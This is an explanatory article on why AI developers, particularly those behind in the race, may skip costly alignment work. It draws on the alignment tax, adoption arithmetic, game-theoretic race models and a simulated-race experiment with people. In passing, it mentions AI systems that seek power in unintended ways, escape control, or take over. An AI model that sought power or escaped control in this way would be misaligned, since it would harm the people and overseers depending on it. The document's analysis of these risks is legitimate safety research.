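# Incentives for lagging or less careful AI developers to skip costly alignment work

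## How a working alignment technique can go unused

AI developers are the companies and laboratories that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Training gives a model its abilities, but doesn't guarantee that it will pursue the goals its developer intended or stay within the limits they set. Alignment is the work of making a model do both, and an alignment technique is a method for doing part of that work. In one common technique, people compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. The goal of alignment is itself debatable. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, call a system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, but concede that all three words are partly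 subjective.

Safeguards are related to alignment techniques, but they limit the harm a model can do whatever its goals are. One example is a filter that blocks requests for help with building a bomb.

Most alignment research is about whether techniques work. But even a technique that always works protects nobody if developers don't use it, and they may have reasons not to. The work takes resources, rivals may skip it, and often no law requires it. Developers who are behind may feel these pressures most, though this isn't obvious.

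### What alignment costs

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the added burden of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a discussion site where many alignment researchers write, this includes developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea.

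Lost performance is the easiest of these to see. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024), one version of the training lowered a model's score by about 12.3 percentage points on SuperNI, a collection of language tasks that test instruction following. The handiest examples of the other drawbacks are hypothetical. In *Ten people on the inside*, a 2025 post, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research imagines a company where ten employees take the danger of misaligned AI seriously. Those ten could otherwise be building products, and Shlegeris gives them 3% of the company's computing power. A commenter thought 0.3% likelier at a company that did not care about the subject. His June 2026 post for Redwood Research, *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, illustrates delay with a measure as burdensome as slowing all of a developer's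 work by 20%.

Some costs of responsible AI development do not appear in test scores or payroll. The costs that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* include the revenue a company gives up when it declines to build a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties, and the advantage it loses by not being first to market.

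Papers on model training use a narrower definition of the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts a model's score on general tasks after safety training from its score before, so a model that improved would have a negative tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts only the drop in reasoning performance and sets the tax at zero if there is none. A technique could have no tax under either definition and still be a nuisance to install. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) therefore counts the complexity of installing a technique as well as any lost capability, and predicts that developers will be more willing to use techniques that add little complexity and lose little capability.

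The alignment tax, which is the performance a model loses when an alignment technique is applied, can vary with model size. Askell, Bai and colleagues gave models of many sizes a 4,600-word prompt made of fictional conversations with a well-behaved assistant. Small models then did worse on language and coding tests, while large ones did about as well as before. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such trade-offs, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

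The LessWrong entry describes two extremes. In one, aligning a system has no drawbacks, so nobody has a reason to release an unaligned one. In the other, alignment removes all of the system's performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. For cases in between, Christiano gives two responses: finding the will to accept the alignment tax and doing research to reduce it.

### Repeatability and adoption

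Suppose one developer has an alignment technique that works. The technique is repeatable if it also works for another developer who applies it properly. It is adopted if the other developer actually applies it to the systems they train, use and release. A technique can be fully repeatable and still not be adopted at all.

Let *r* be the probability that the technique works for a developer who applies it properly, and let *a* be the probability that a given developer applies it. If a developer who skips the technique counts as a failure, each developer succeeds with probability *ra*. If *n* developers act independently, all of them succeed with probability (*ra*)ⁿ. With ten developers and *r* = 0.99, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, if everyone applies the technique. If each developer applies it with probability 0.8, the chance falls to 0.792¹⁰, or about 10%. Perfecting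 the technique would raise that only to about 11%, while increasing *a* from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise it to about 32%.

Requiring all ten to succeed is a strict standard. If a failure harms only one developer's customers, eight successes out of ten might be a decent result. But the standard fits the case that worries many alignment researchers most, in which one powerful system that escapes control could do damage everywhere. In that case, *n* may also be larger than it looks, because anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) and undo its alignment by retraining it.

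The formula's weak point is its assumption that developers' choices are independent. A law binds every developer in a country. Several developers may build on the same open-weight model or buy monitoring software from the same supplier, and so share its protections or flaws. An accident or experiment that persuades one company of a danger will probably persuade others. One developer's choice can also change another's. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield describe a company that cuts its safety spending to go faster. The cut improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to do the same.

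These links can change the answer a great deal even if average adoption stays at 80%. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a law passes and all ten developers apply the technique, and a 20% chance that it fails and none do. All ten then succeed about 72% of the time. Now suppose instead that eight developers always apply the technique and two never do. The chance that all ten succeed is then zero, however good the technique is. Estimating that chance therefore requires knowing which developers skip the technique and why, as well as the average adoption rate.

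### Four reasons for skipping

A developer may leave a working alignment technique unused because it costs too much, because a rival may gain an advantage, because the developer does not believe the danger is real, or because nobody requires the work. These reasons tend to occur together, so it helps to consider each one as if the other three were absent.

Cost alone can keep a working technique out of use, even at a developer that has no rivals, believes in the danger and is legally required to act. If cost is the reason, the developer should use cheap techniques and skip expensive ones, and richer developers should use more of the expensive ones. If the cost were high enough, the developer would break the rule or give up the project. Friction deters use in the same way. The ten employees in *Ten people on the inside* can keep only measures that are cheap and easy for colleagues to comply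 with, because anything that makes someone else's work harder will not last. One commenter replied that almost no useful measure meets that condition.

Rivalry can lead a developer to skip even an inexpensive technique. A week's delay costs little money, but it may matter in a winner-take-all race, where nearly all the reward goes to whoever finishes first. A developer that skips the technique for this reason alone would apply it if its rivals vanished or had to apply it too, so it ought to welcome a rule that bound everyone. The rule has to cover the rivals, though, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that countries face the same difficulty when they believe other countries are not taking comparable measures. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) offers a technical way out. Gooen responds to the usual objection that a developer with a large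 safety tax will lose business to one without it. The objection assumes a tax on every action, Gooen argues, but developers could reserve the expensive, very safe systems for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk.

A developer that sees no danger will skip a cheap alignment technique even without competitors. Making the technique cheaper or getting companies to agree not to race would therefore not change its behaviour, though evidence of the danger might. A legal requirement would get some compliance, probably about as much as an inspector could check. A developer's disbelief in the danger does not have to be a considered opinion. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out that neural networks are hard to interpret, so a company can be overconfident about its own system in good faith. Much also depends on safety culture, the shared beliefs, habits and lines of authority that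 decide how an organisation treats risk in practice. For example, product teams may ignore a danger that worries the chief executive.

On its own, the lack of a requirement is a weaker reason than the other three. A developer that believes in the danger, has no rival and can apply the technique cheaply will usually do so even if no law requires it. The remaining risk is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the one deciding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated intimate imagery, where the victims bear harms that the developer's costs do not reflect. If no other reason applied, one would expect developers to protect themselves and their customers but neglect outsiders.

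Requirements matter more when combined with the other reasons. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield ask why pharmaceutical companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, don't compete by cutting safety further and further. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures, so the companies still compete but keep safety above a minimum level.

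### The part of safety that competition does not supply

Developers have commercial reasons to do much safety work without outside pressure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), gives the example of a house-cleaning robot whose faulty goals would lead it to kill the cat. Nobody would buy such a robot, so its maker has to fix the goals before it can sell any. Failures after release are expensive too. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Carlsmith worries about systems that behave well enough to attract users but would, in some circumstances, seek power in unintended ways. If such systems are much easier to build than aligned ones, commercial caution may not stop their release.

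The governance researcher Allan Dafoe drew a similar distinction when a reader challenged the essay *AI governance* (2020). Dafoe had written that intense competition pushes decision-makers to cut corners on safety. The reader objected that carmakers and sellers of baby products advertise their safety, and that customers pay extra for it. Dafoe replied that "safety" in the essay referred to the safety of the developer, and maybe of the world, rather than the safety a customer shops for, and suggested defining it as "the parts of safety that are not an input to performance".

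The reader also held that externalities were the whole problem, and that competition would do no harm if an unsafe AI endangered only its developer and its customers. Dafoe agreed that externalities make a race much worse, but did not think a race requires them, because people in a contest can rationally accept more danger to themselves to keep up.

In the debate about skipped work, "safety" usually means the work that developers have no commercial reason to do. Carlsmith notes that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, seemed to have a lot of medical knowledge that users had trouble getting out of it, partly because OpenAI had trained it to predict text rather than to help people. Training a model to be helpful is alignment work, but it also makes a better product. Developers' willingness to do it is therefore weak evidence that they would also pay for a technique whose only benefit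 is to prevent a rare catastrophe.

### The safety budget

In Redwood Research's model, a developer will sacrifice only so much usefulness for safety, and it chooses the measures that add the most safety per unit of usefulness lost.

A developer may leave a working alignment technique unused because other techniques remove more risk within the slowdown it will accept. Suppose that limit is 10%. A request filter slows the developer by 2% and removes 20 units of risk. Monitoring the company's internal AI use slows it by 4% and removes 24 units. A long programme of testing before release removes 40 units but slows it by 10%. The developer chooses the filter and the monitoring, which together remove 44 units, and the remaining 4% is too little for the testing. It could use all three if researchers cut the slowdown from testing to 4%, or if someone persuaded it to accept a 16% slowdown overall.

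Shlegeris describes two situations in which the model holds. In the first, a "rushed reasonable developer" fully shares the safety advocate's concerns but is under pressure, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and the developer thinks letting it catch up would be disastrous. This developer may be right to skip some techniques, since it believes delay is dangerous too. In the second, "limited political will", the developer cares much less about the danger, but valued employees can extract concessions of their choosing, up to some limit on the total burden on the developer.

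The model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities. A company answering to regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will choose whatever satisfies them at the least cost, so it may pick a visible measure of little value over an obscure one that works. A legal ceiling on total risk would in theory restore the efficient choice. Shlegeris thinks such a ceiling is implausible because he expects companies to run something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, and a government that believed those figures would do something far more drastic than set a limit.

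### Being behind and being careless

A leader is the developer with the most capable systems, and a laggard is one whose systems are behind. Neither term implies anything about how careful the developer is. *Ten people on the inside* considers an "irresponsible leader" followed by responsible companies, and suggests that those companies might do best to prioritize producing safety research the leader can import over reducing the risks from their own systems. It also considers a case where several companies are level with one another and some are careless. The rushed reasonable developer may be a careful leader that skips work anyway.

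Lagging developers still have reasons to skip more alignment work, since they are trying to catch up and may have less to spend. Redwood Research's model implies that a developer making faster progress will invest more in safety, because it benefits less from each further gain in capability. Shlegeris adds that this effect is smaller than one might expect, because advances leak between companies through products, hires and conversation.

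Other considerations suggest that lagging developers may have less reason to skip alignment work. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield cite business research on the advantages of arriving late: a follower can use the front-runner's research without paying for it, presumably including published alignment techniques, and knows more about what regulators will demand. Dafoe argued in the same exchange that a developer gains little by putting more into winning if it is so far ahead or behind that extra effort would not change who wins. The incentive is strongest when rivals are almost level, so by this reasoning a laggard close behind the leader has more cause to cut corners than one too far back to catch up.

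## Game-theoretic models of when cutting safety pays

Game theory can turn an argument like Dafoe's into a calculation. The modeller specifies what each developer gains by winning the race and loses in a disaster, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would do better by changing only its own. None of the models below is based on data about how real companies behave, so their numbers are only illustrative. The models are useful for tracing how conclusions depend on assumptions, and on several points plausible assumptions lead to opposite conclusions.

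### A race to build the first AI

The usual starting point is the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, describes capability as how quickly a firm could develop the AI, given its talent, money and other resources, if it took no precautions. Each team also chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

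A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Complete safety always lowers a developer's score by one point, so precautions matter less to the outcome when μ is large. Halving this penalty would have the same effect as doubling μ, so a high μ corresponds to a low alignment tax.

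### How careful each team chooses to be

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the teams are in identical positions, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this level of ignorance in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, because a team gets *s* on average if it wins and *s*(1 − *e*) if a rival does. The cut therefore gains the team ε*se*/μ. It also costs the team ε/*n*, because the team might have won anyway and its AI is now slightly more likely to fail. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

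*s* = μ/(*en*)

or complete safety if μ/(*en*) is more than 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose safety of 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. An extra rival makes it less likely that a team will win and suffer from its own carelessness.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. Safety then depends on capability. Stronger teams spend part of their advantage on safety, which bunches the scores together and lets a small cut overtake more rivals. If *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, the gain and cost of a small cut are equal when

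*se*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′)

and the solution is

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and μ = *e* = 1, each team's safety is half its capability. A team with capability 0.2 chooses safety of 0.1, and a team with capability 0.9 chooses 0.45. The weaker team is less careful because it wins only if its rival is weaker still, so it seldom pays for its own recklessness. But if these two teams meet, the weaker one loses, by a score of 0.1 to 0.45. The most capable team always wins in this version of the model, so weaker teams' carelessness never causes a disaster directly.

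If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then get about *s* − Δ from winning, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) from letting the leader win. The leader is safe from a challenge once these are equal, so it chooses

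*s* = Δ/*e*

or complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*. At *e* = 1, a leader with capability 0.9 chooses safety of 0.7 if its rival's capability is 0.2, but only 0.1 if its rival's is 0.8. In this version it is the leader who cuts safety, and it does so because a rival is close.

The formulas in *Racing to the precipice* give the following chances of disaster at maximum enmity (*e* = 1):

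| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, disaster is less likely when safety precautions slow teams down less. It is always least likely when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, but which of the other two columns is safer varies. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the chance of disaster is about 56% when teams know only their own capabilities and 42% when they know each other's. Adding teams can also lower the risk. When teams know only their own capabilities, enmity is 1 and μ is 10, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less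 likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival, which is why teams take so much risk when enmity is high. The second is that the race ends with the first AI. A team that finishes second releases nothing, so laggards can affect safety only through the competitive pressure they put on the leader. The model therefore can't be used to assess whether a laggard that skipped its alignment work would cause a disaster by releasing a dangerous system a year later.

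### More firms and a prize not worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) treats safety as a budget decision, whereas Armstrong and colleagues treat it as a handicap on a team's score. In the model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

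When there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that they do this because a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race.

Suppose AGI would give the winner a payoff of 100 if it went well and every firm a payoff of −200 if it went badly, and that it has a 60% chance of going badly whoever builds it. The winner's expected payoff is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 200 = −80. A firm that drops out while its rival continues can expect −120, because it still faces the risk of catastrophe but has no chance of the prize. If it stays in with an even chance of winning, it can expect −100. So it races, even though it would prefer that no firm did. Bueno de Mesquita suggested in the same article that this could explain why companies building AI also ask for rules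 that would bind the whole industry.

The effect of resources also depends on the number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make AGI safer when there are few enough firms for it to be worth achieving, because firms can do more safety work alongside development, but they make it more dangerous when the market is more crowded. Making every developer richer would therefore not reliably lead to more alignment work. The result doesn't show how a poor laggard would behave next to a rich leader, because it concerns resources per firm across the market.

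### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

A developer might hurry because it wants its rewards soon, because others bear most of the risk it creates, or because it wants to beat its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these motives and calculates the size of each.

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A slower lab has learned more about safety by the time it reaches each dangerous level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

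The main quantity is how much risk a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Gan measures risk as cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly danger. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 12%, which corresponds to about an 11% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace for all three labs in their joint interest, a month's delay would be worthwhile if it removed 0.25% of hazard, because the only cost would be waiting longer for the rewards. A lab deciding for itself demands 8.3%. This is the sum of three parts:

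- 0.25% comes from discounting, the preference for earlier rewards.
- 0.50% comes from the externality. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so a month must remove three times as much hazard to make up for the wait.
- 7.5% comes from the contest, because a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize.

In Gan's main scenario, racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they spend 0.06%, take 69 months and have a 6% chance. Removing only the contest lowers the racing labs' chance of catastrophe to 12%, while removing only the externality lowers it to 33%. The contest therefore accounts for about 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, and 39% if Gan removes the externality first, for an average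 of 65%. Neither order gives the contest's true share, because the two motives multiply each other.

The contest's 7.5% also depends heavily on how Gan set up the calculation. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the contest's strength to produce that behaviour, so the 7.5% is what remains after accounting for discounting and the externality. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance is 25% instead, a lab demands only 1.7% for a month's delay and the contest's average share falls to 44%, so the externality accounts for more of the difference.

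Adding labs increases the risk here as well. Labs devote 11% of their computing power to capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three and 95% when there are four, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. These figures assume that each lab contributes less danger when there are more labs. If each new lab contributes its full danger instead, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

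Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. Gan is less optimistic about what one careful developer can achieve. In Gan's main scenario, when one lab adopts the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement that would come from binding all three labs. If the prize were smaller relative to what a lab keeps without winning, a small slowdown by one lab would make the others speed up.

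Every lab in this model devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety, so skipping alignment work here means leaving less time to develop better safety techniques. A lab in a hurry otherwise uses the same techniques as a patient one. Labs also earn nothing from customers during the race, so buyers who would pay for a safer product have no influence.

In Gan's model, when every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the labs raise the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also controlled their pace. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which audits safety without limiting speed, will not slow the race.

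*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on races between countries, finds a similar reaction. Making a technology safer can encourage a country to deploy a more dangerous version, sometimes dangerous enough to raise the total risk. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, reducing how much safety work slows developers always lowers the risk. A developer has less reason to skip a technique that slows it down less, but a technique that protects better can make it seem safe to go faster.

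### When two profit-seeking firms hold back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask whether two firms that care only about profit would ever slow down without government intervention. Each firm can develop AI at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change speed at any time. Alignment research and institutions improve at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, and their progress sets a safety threshold. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If both stay at the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, there is no risk.

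The simplest case has the same disaster rate, λ, at every level above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Racing adds 1 − *g* to a firm's speed compared with pacing. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If one firm is going to race anyway, the other gains (1 − *g*)α by racing too, because its rival's progress no longer depends on its choice. Comparing the disaster rate with these two gains gives three outcomes. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, they are:

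- If λ is below 0.5, the firms race. The extra profit is worth the risk even when both do it.
- If λ is between 0.5 and 1, the firms may race or pace. Both would prefer to pace, but each races if it expects the other to.
- If λ is above 1, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. A firm would slow down at times even against a rival that never did.

The middle case matches the common complaint that a company would slow down if its rivals did. The loss from slowing down first can be small. In one example with a risk in this range, a leader slightly ahead of a rival that never slows gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up, so it races. Faster safety progress and greater patience make pacing easier to sustain. Greater danger does too, because both firms lose everything in a disaster.

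In this model, when the firms pace, the one behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits for it or for the safety threshold. A leader already too far above the threshold does not wait, because the delay would sacrifice too much growth and the danger would continue in the meantime.

### Whether it helps to see what rivals are doing

Real developers often have more capable systems internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by assuming that a new system stays hidden for a fixed period before deployment and produces profit and risk only once deployed. A firm can then break an understanding to pace and build a lead before its rival notices, and a longer deployment lag allows a larger lead. When the risk is in the middle range, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough.

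With the disaster rate of 0.75 and discount rate of 3 used above, their formula gives a limit about 0.27 times as long as a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. They suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal progress.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous, but the models differ in what a developer can do with that information. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety only once, so a leader that learns a rival is close can't wait to see whether the rival would hold back too, and can only cut its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching and responding to each other, so a firm that slows down can be fairly confident that its rival will notice.

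*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop developing but never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm at that point knows that its rival will see it stop and will then want to stop too. If each firm is slow enough to learn that the other has stopped, both may race forever, in which case a disaster is certain to happen eventually.

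Monitoring rivals works only if firms also trust each other. If each firm thinks its rival is likely to be the kind that never stops, the only equilibrium is for both to race to disaster. At moderate levels of trust, finding out somewhat sooner whether a rival has stopped can do harm at first, because each firm prefers to wait for confirmation before stopping itself. Finding out sooner still restores an equilibrium in which both stop early.

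Another reason the effect of information is mixed may be that countries can learn either that they are far apart or that they are close together, with opposite effects on the danger. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) make this point using a race model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the odds of winning.

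These results suggest that the effect of openness depends on what is shared. Revealing how capable a lab's systems are can push a rival to hurry, but letting the rival verify that the lab has slowed down can help both to stop. In Gan's model, labs that immediately published all their capability findings would slow to the pace of the common rule, since none could get ahead. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

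### Why a developer that is behind may gamble

The weaker teams in *Racing to the precipice* cut safety recklessly but never win, because capability alone decides the ranking. If luck also affects who wins, a laggard has a reason to cut safety, since it probably wasn't going to win anyway and so has little to lose from a disaster.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that might build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Each country either races or pauses to concentrate on safety. A country that pauses can still win, but it moves more slowly. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

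Their formulas can show when a laggard would race against a paused leader. Suppose the winner takes everything, a safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −2, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. If both pause, the laggard wins 12% of the time, for an expected value of 0.12. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, it wins 38% of the time. Each of those wins carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and so is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55 on average, which makes racing worth about 0.21, more than the 0.12 from pausing.

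The leader, by contrast, gets about 0.51 by pausing and 0.45 by racing if the laggard is racing, so it pauses even though it knows the laggard won't. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". With these numbers, the leader pauses against a racing laggard if a catastrophe is at least 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard would join a pausing leader only if a catastrophe were about 3.6 times as bad. If the two countries were level and a catastrophe were twice as bad, they would have the same incentives, and either both pausing or both racing would be stable.

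A laggard's willingness to gamble also depends on how far behind it is. Stafford and colleagues study two countries whose knowledge of a technology grows partly by chance. In each period, a country can deploy what it has, deploy a safer but less powerful version, or wait until it understands the technology better. A laggard that is too far behind waits, because even a reckless version would probably lose. A laggard that doesn't much mind its rival winning also waits. A laggard is dangerous when it is hostile to its rival and fairly close behind, because it has a real chance of winning but only if it cuts corners. It may also push the leader into taking more risk.

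This leads to another disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model a narrower gap always makes the leader less careful when teams know everyone's capability. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a narrower gap can reduce the danger when rivals are very hostile, because a laggard that catches up no longer needs to gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports behaviour that fits this account. In its simulated race, being ahead made people less likely to choose the unsafe option, and falling behind kept them choosing it.

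Being behind does not always strengthen the incentive to race. Gan's labs start level, but the payoff formula can also describe a lab that is a year behind two level rivals. The contest then gives that lab about 16% less incentive to hurry than if all three were level, and the same is true for a lab that is a year ahead. This supports Dafoe's view that the pressure is greatest when rivals are nearly level. Gan's labs keep a valuable business even if they lose, so a laggard still has something to protect, whereas a laggard that loses in the winner-take-all example from Roussel and colleagues is left with nothing.

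Most of these models leave out the damage that a developer could do after losing the race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, only the more capable firm creates risk, so a follower adds none by racing to catch up. Roussel and colleagues end the race at the first superintelligence, although they acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own. Gan counts the danger from every lab, including slow ones, but assumes that labs apply what they know about safety, so a lab that takes longer benefits from everything it has learned in the meantime.

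## Experiments with people and language models in simulated AI races

Game-theoretic models assume that developers work out their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a race. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and matched them in anonymous pairs. Each participant played a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between options labelled Safe and Unsafe, then saw each other's choice.

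Choosing Safe moved a player's company forward 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved it 1.5. In each round, players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A player therefore earned 1.4 points more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

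At the end of the race, players who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from it if they won or tied, but not if they finished behind. A winning or tied player's chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. With the 60% cap, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

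In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect slightly more, 61 points, with the 10% cap, but only 27 with the 60% cap and 7 with the 90% cap. At the two higher caps, the players therefore did better if both chose Safe, although each was tempted to go faster.

### Two predictions that failed

Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, publicly recording them before collecting data. One was that people would play Safe more often when the cap was 90% than when it was 60%. But from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe at nearly the same rate under both caps, 56.4% of the time with the 90% cap and 55.8% with the 60% cap. The other prediction was that people who generally like risk would play Unsafe more often. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles,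 ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 points and 70. Their picks did not predict how often they played Unsafe.

The researchers added the 10% cap after seeing how the first participants behaved. Unsafe play was higher in the 10% group, at 64.0%, than in each of the other groups. These differences were statistically significant in direct comparisons, but not in regressions that controlled for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups are also hard to compare because Domingos and Han ran each cap at a different time, and 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

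### Copying a rival and falling behind

After these predictions failed, Domingos and Han ran an exploratory analysis, looking for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made after the first round. Searching without a fixed prediction is more likely to turn up patterns that arose by chance, so a new experiment needs to confirm the results.

The clearest pattern was people copying their opponents. In the fullest regression, an opponent's Unsafe choice in the previous round had a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who had just chosen Safe and was about level in the race, this multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8, raising a 50% chance to 65%, for example.

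The evidence on falling behind is weaker. Domingos and Han ran two full versions of the regression, which differed only in whether they accounted for a player's first move. With the first move included, each step of lead lowered the tendency to play Unsafe by 0.296 (p = 0.048). Without it, the figure was 0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113). Both figures apply only when both players had just chosen Safe. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients add up to an effect of about 0.2 in the opposite direction, so those who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. In simpler versions with one coefficient for all situations, players who were ahead also tended to play Unsafe more, but the effect was not significant.

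Domingos and Han had preregistered a type of regression that gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play, which makes it harder to mistake a generally aggressive pair for two players reacting to each other. In it, neither the opponent's last move (p = 0.057) nor race position (p = 0.064) was quite significant. The strongest predictor was the player's own last move, and people who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again.

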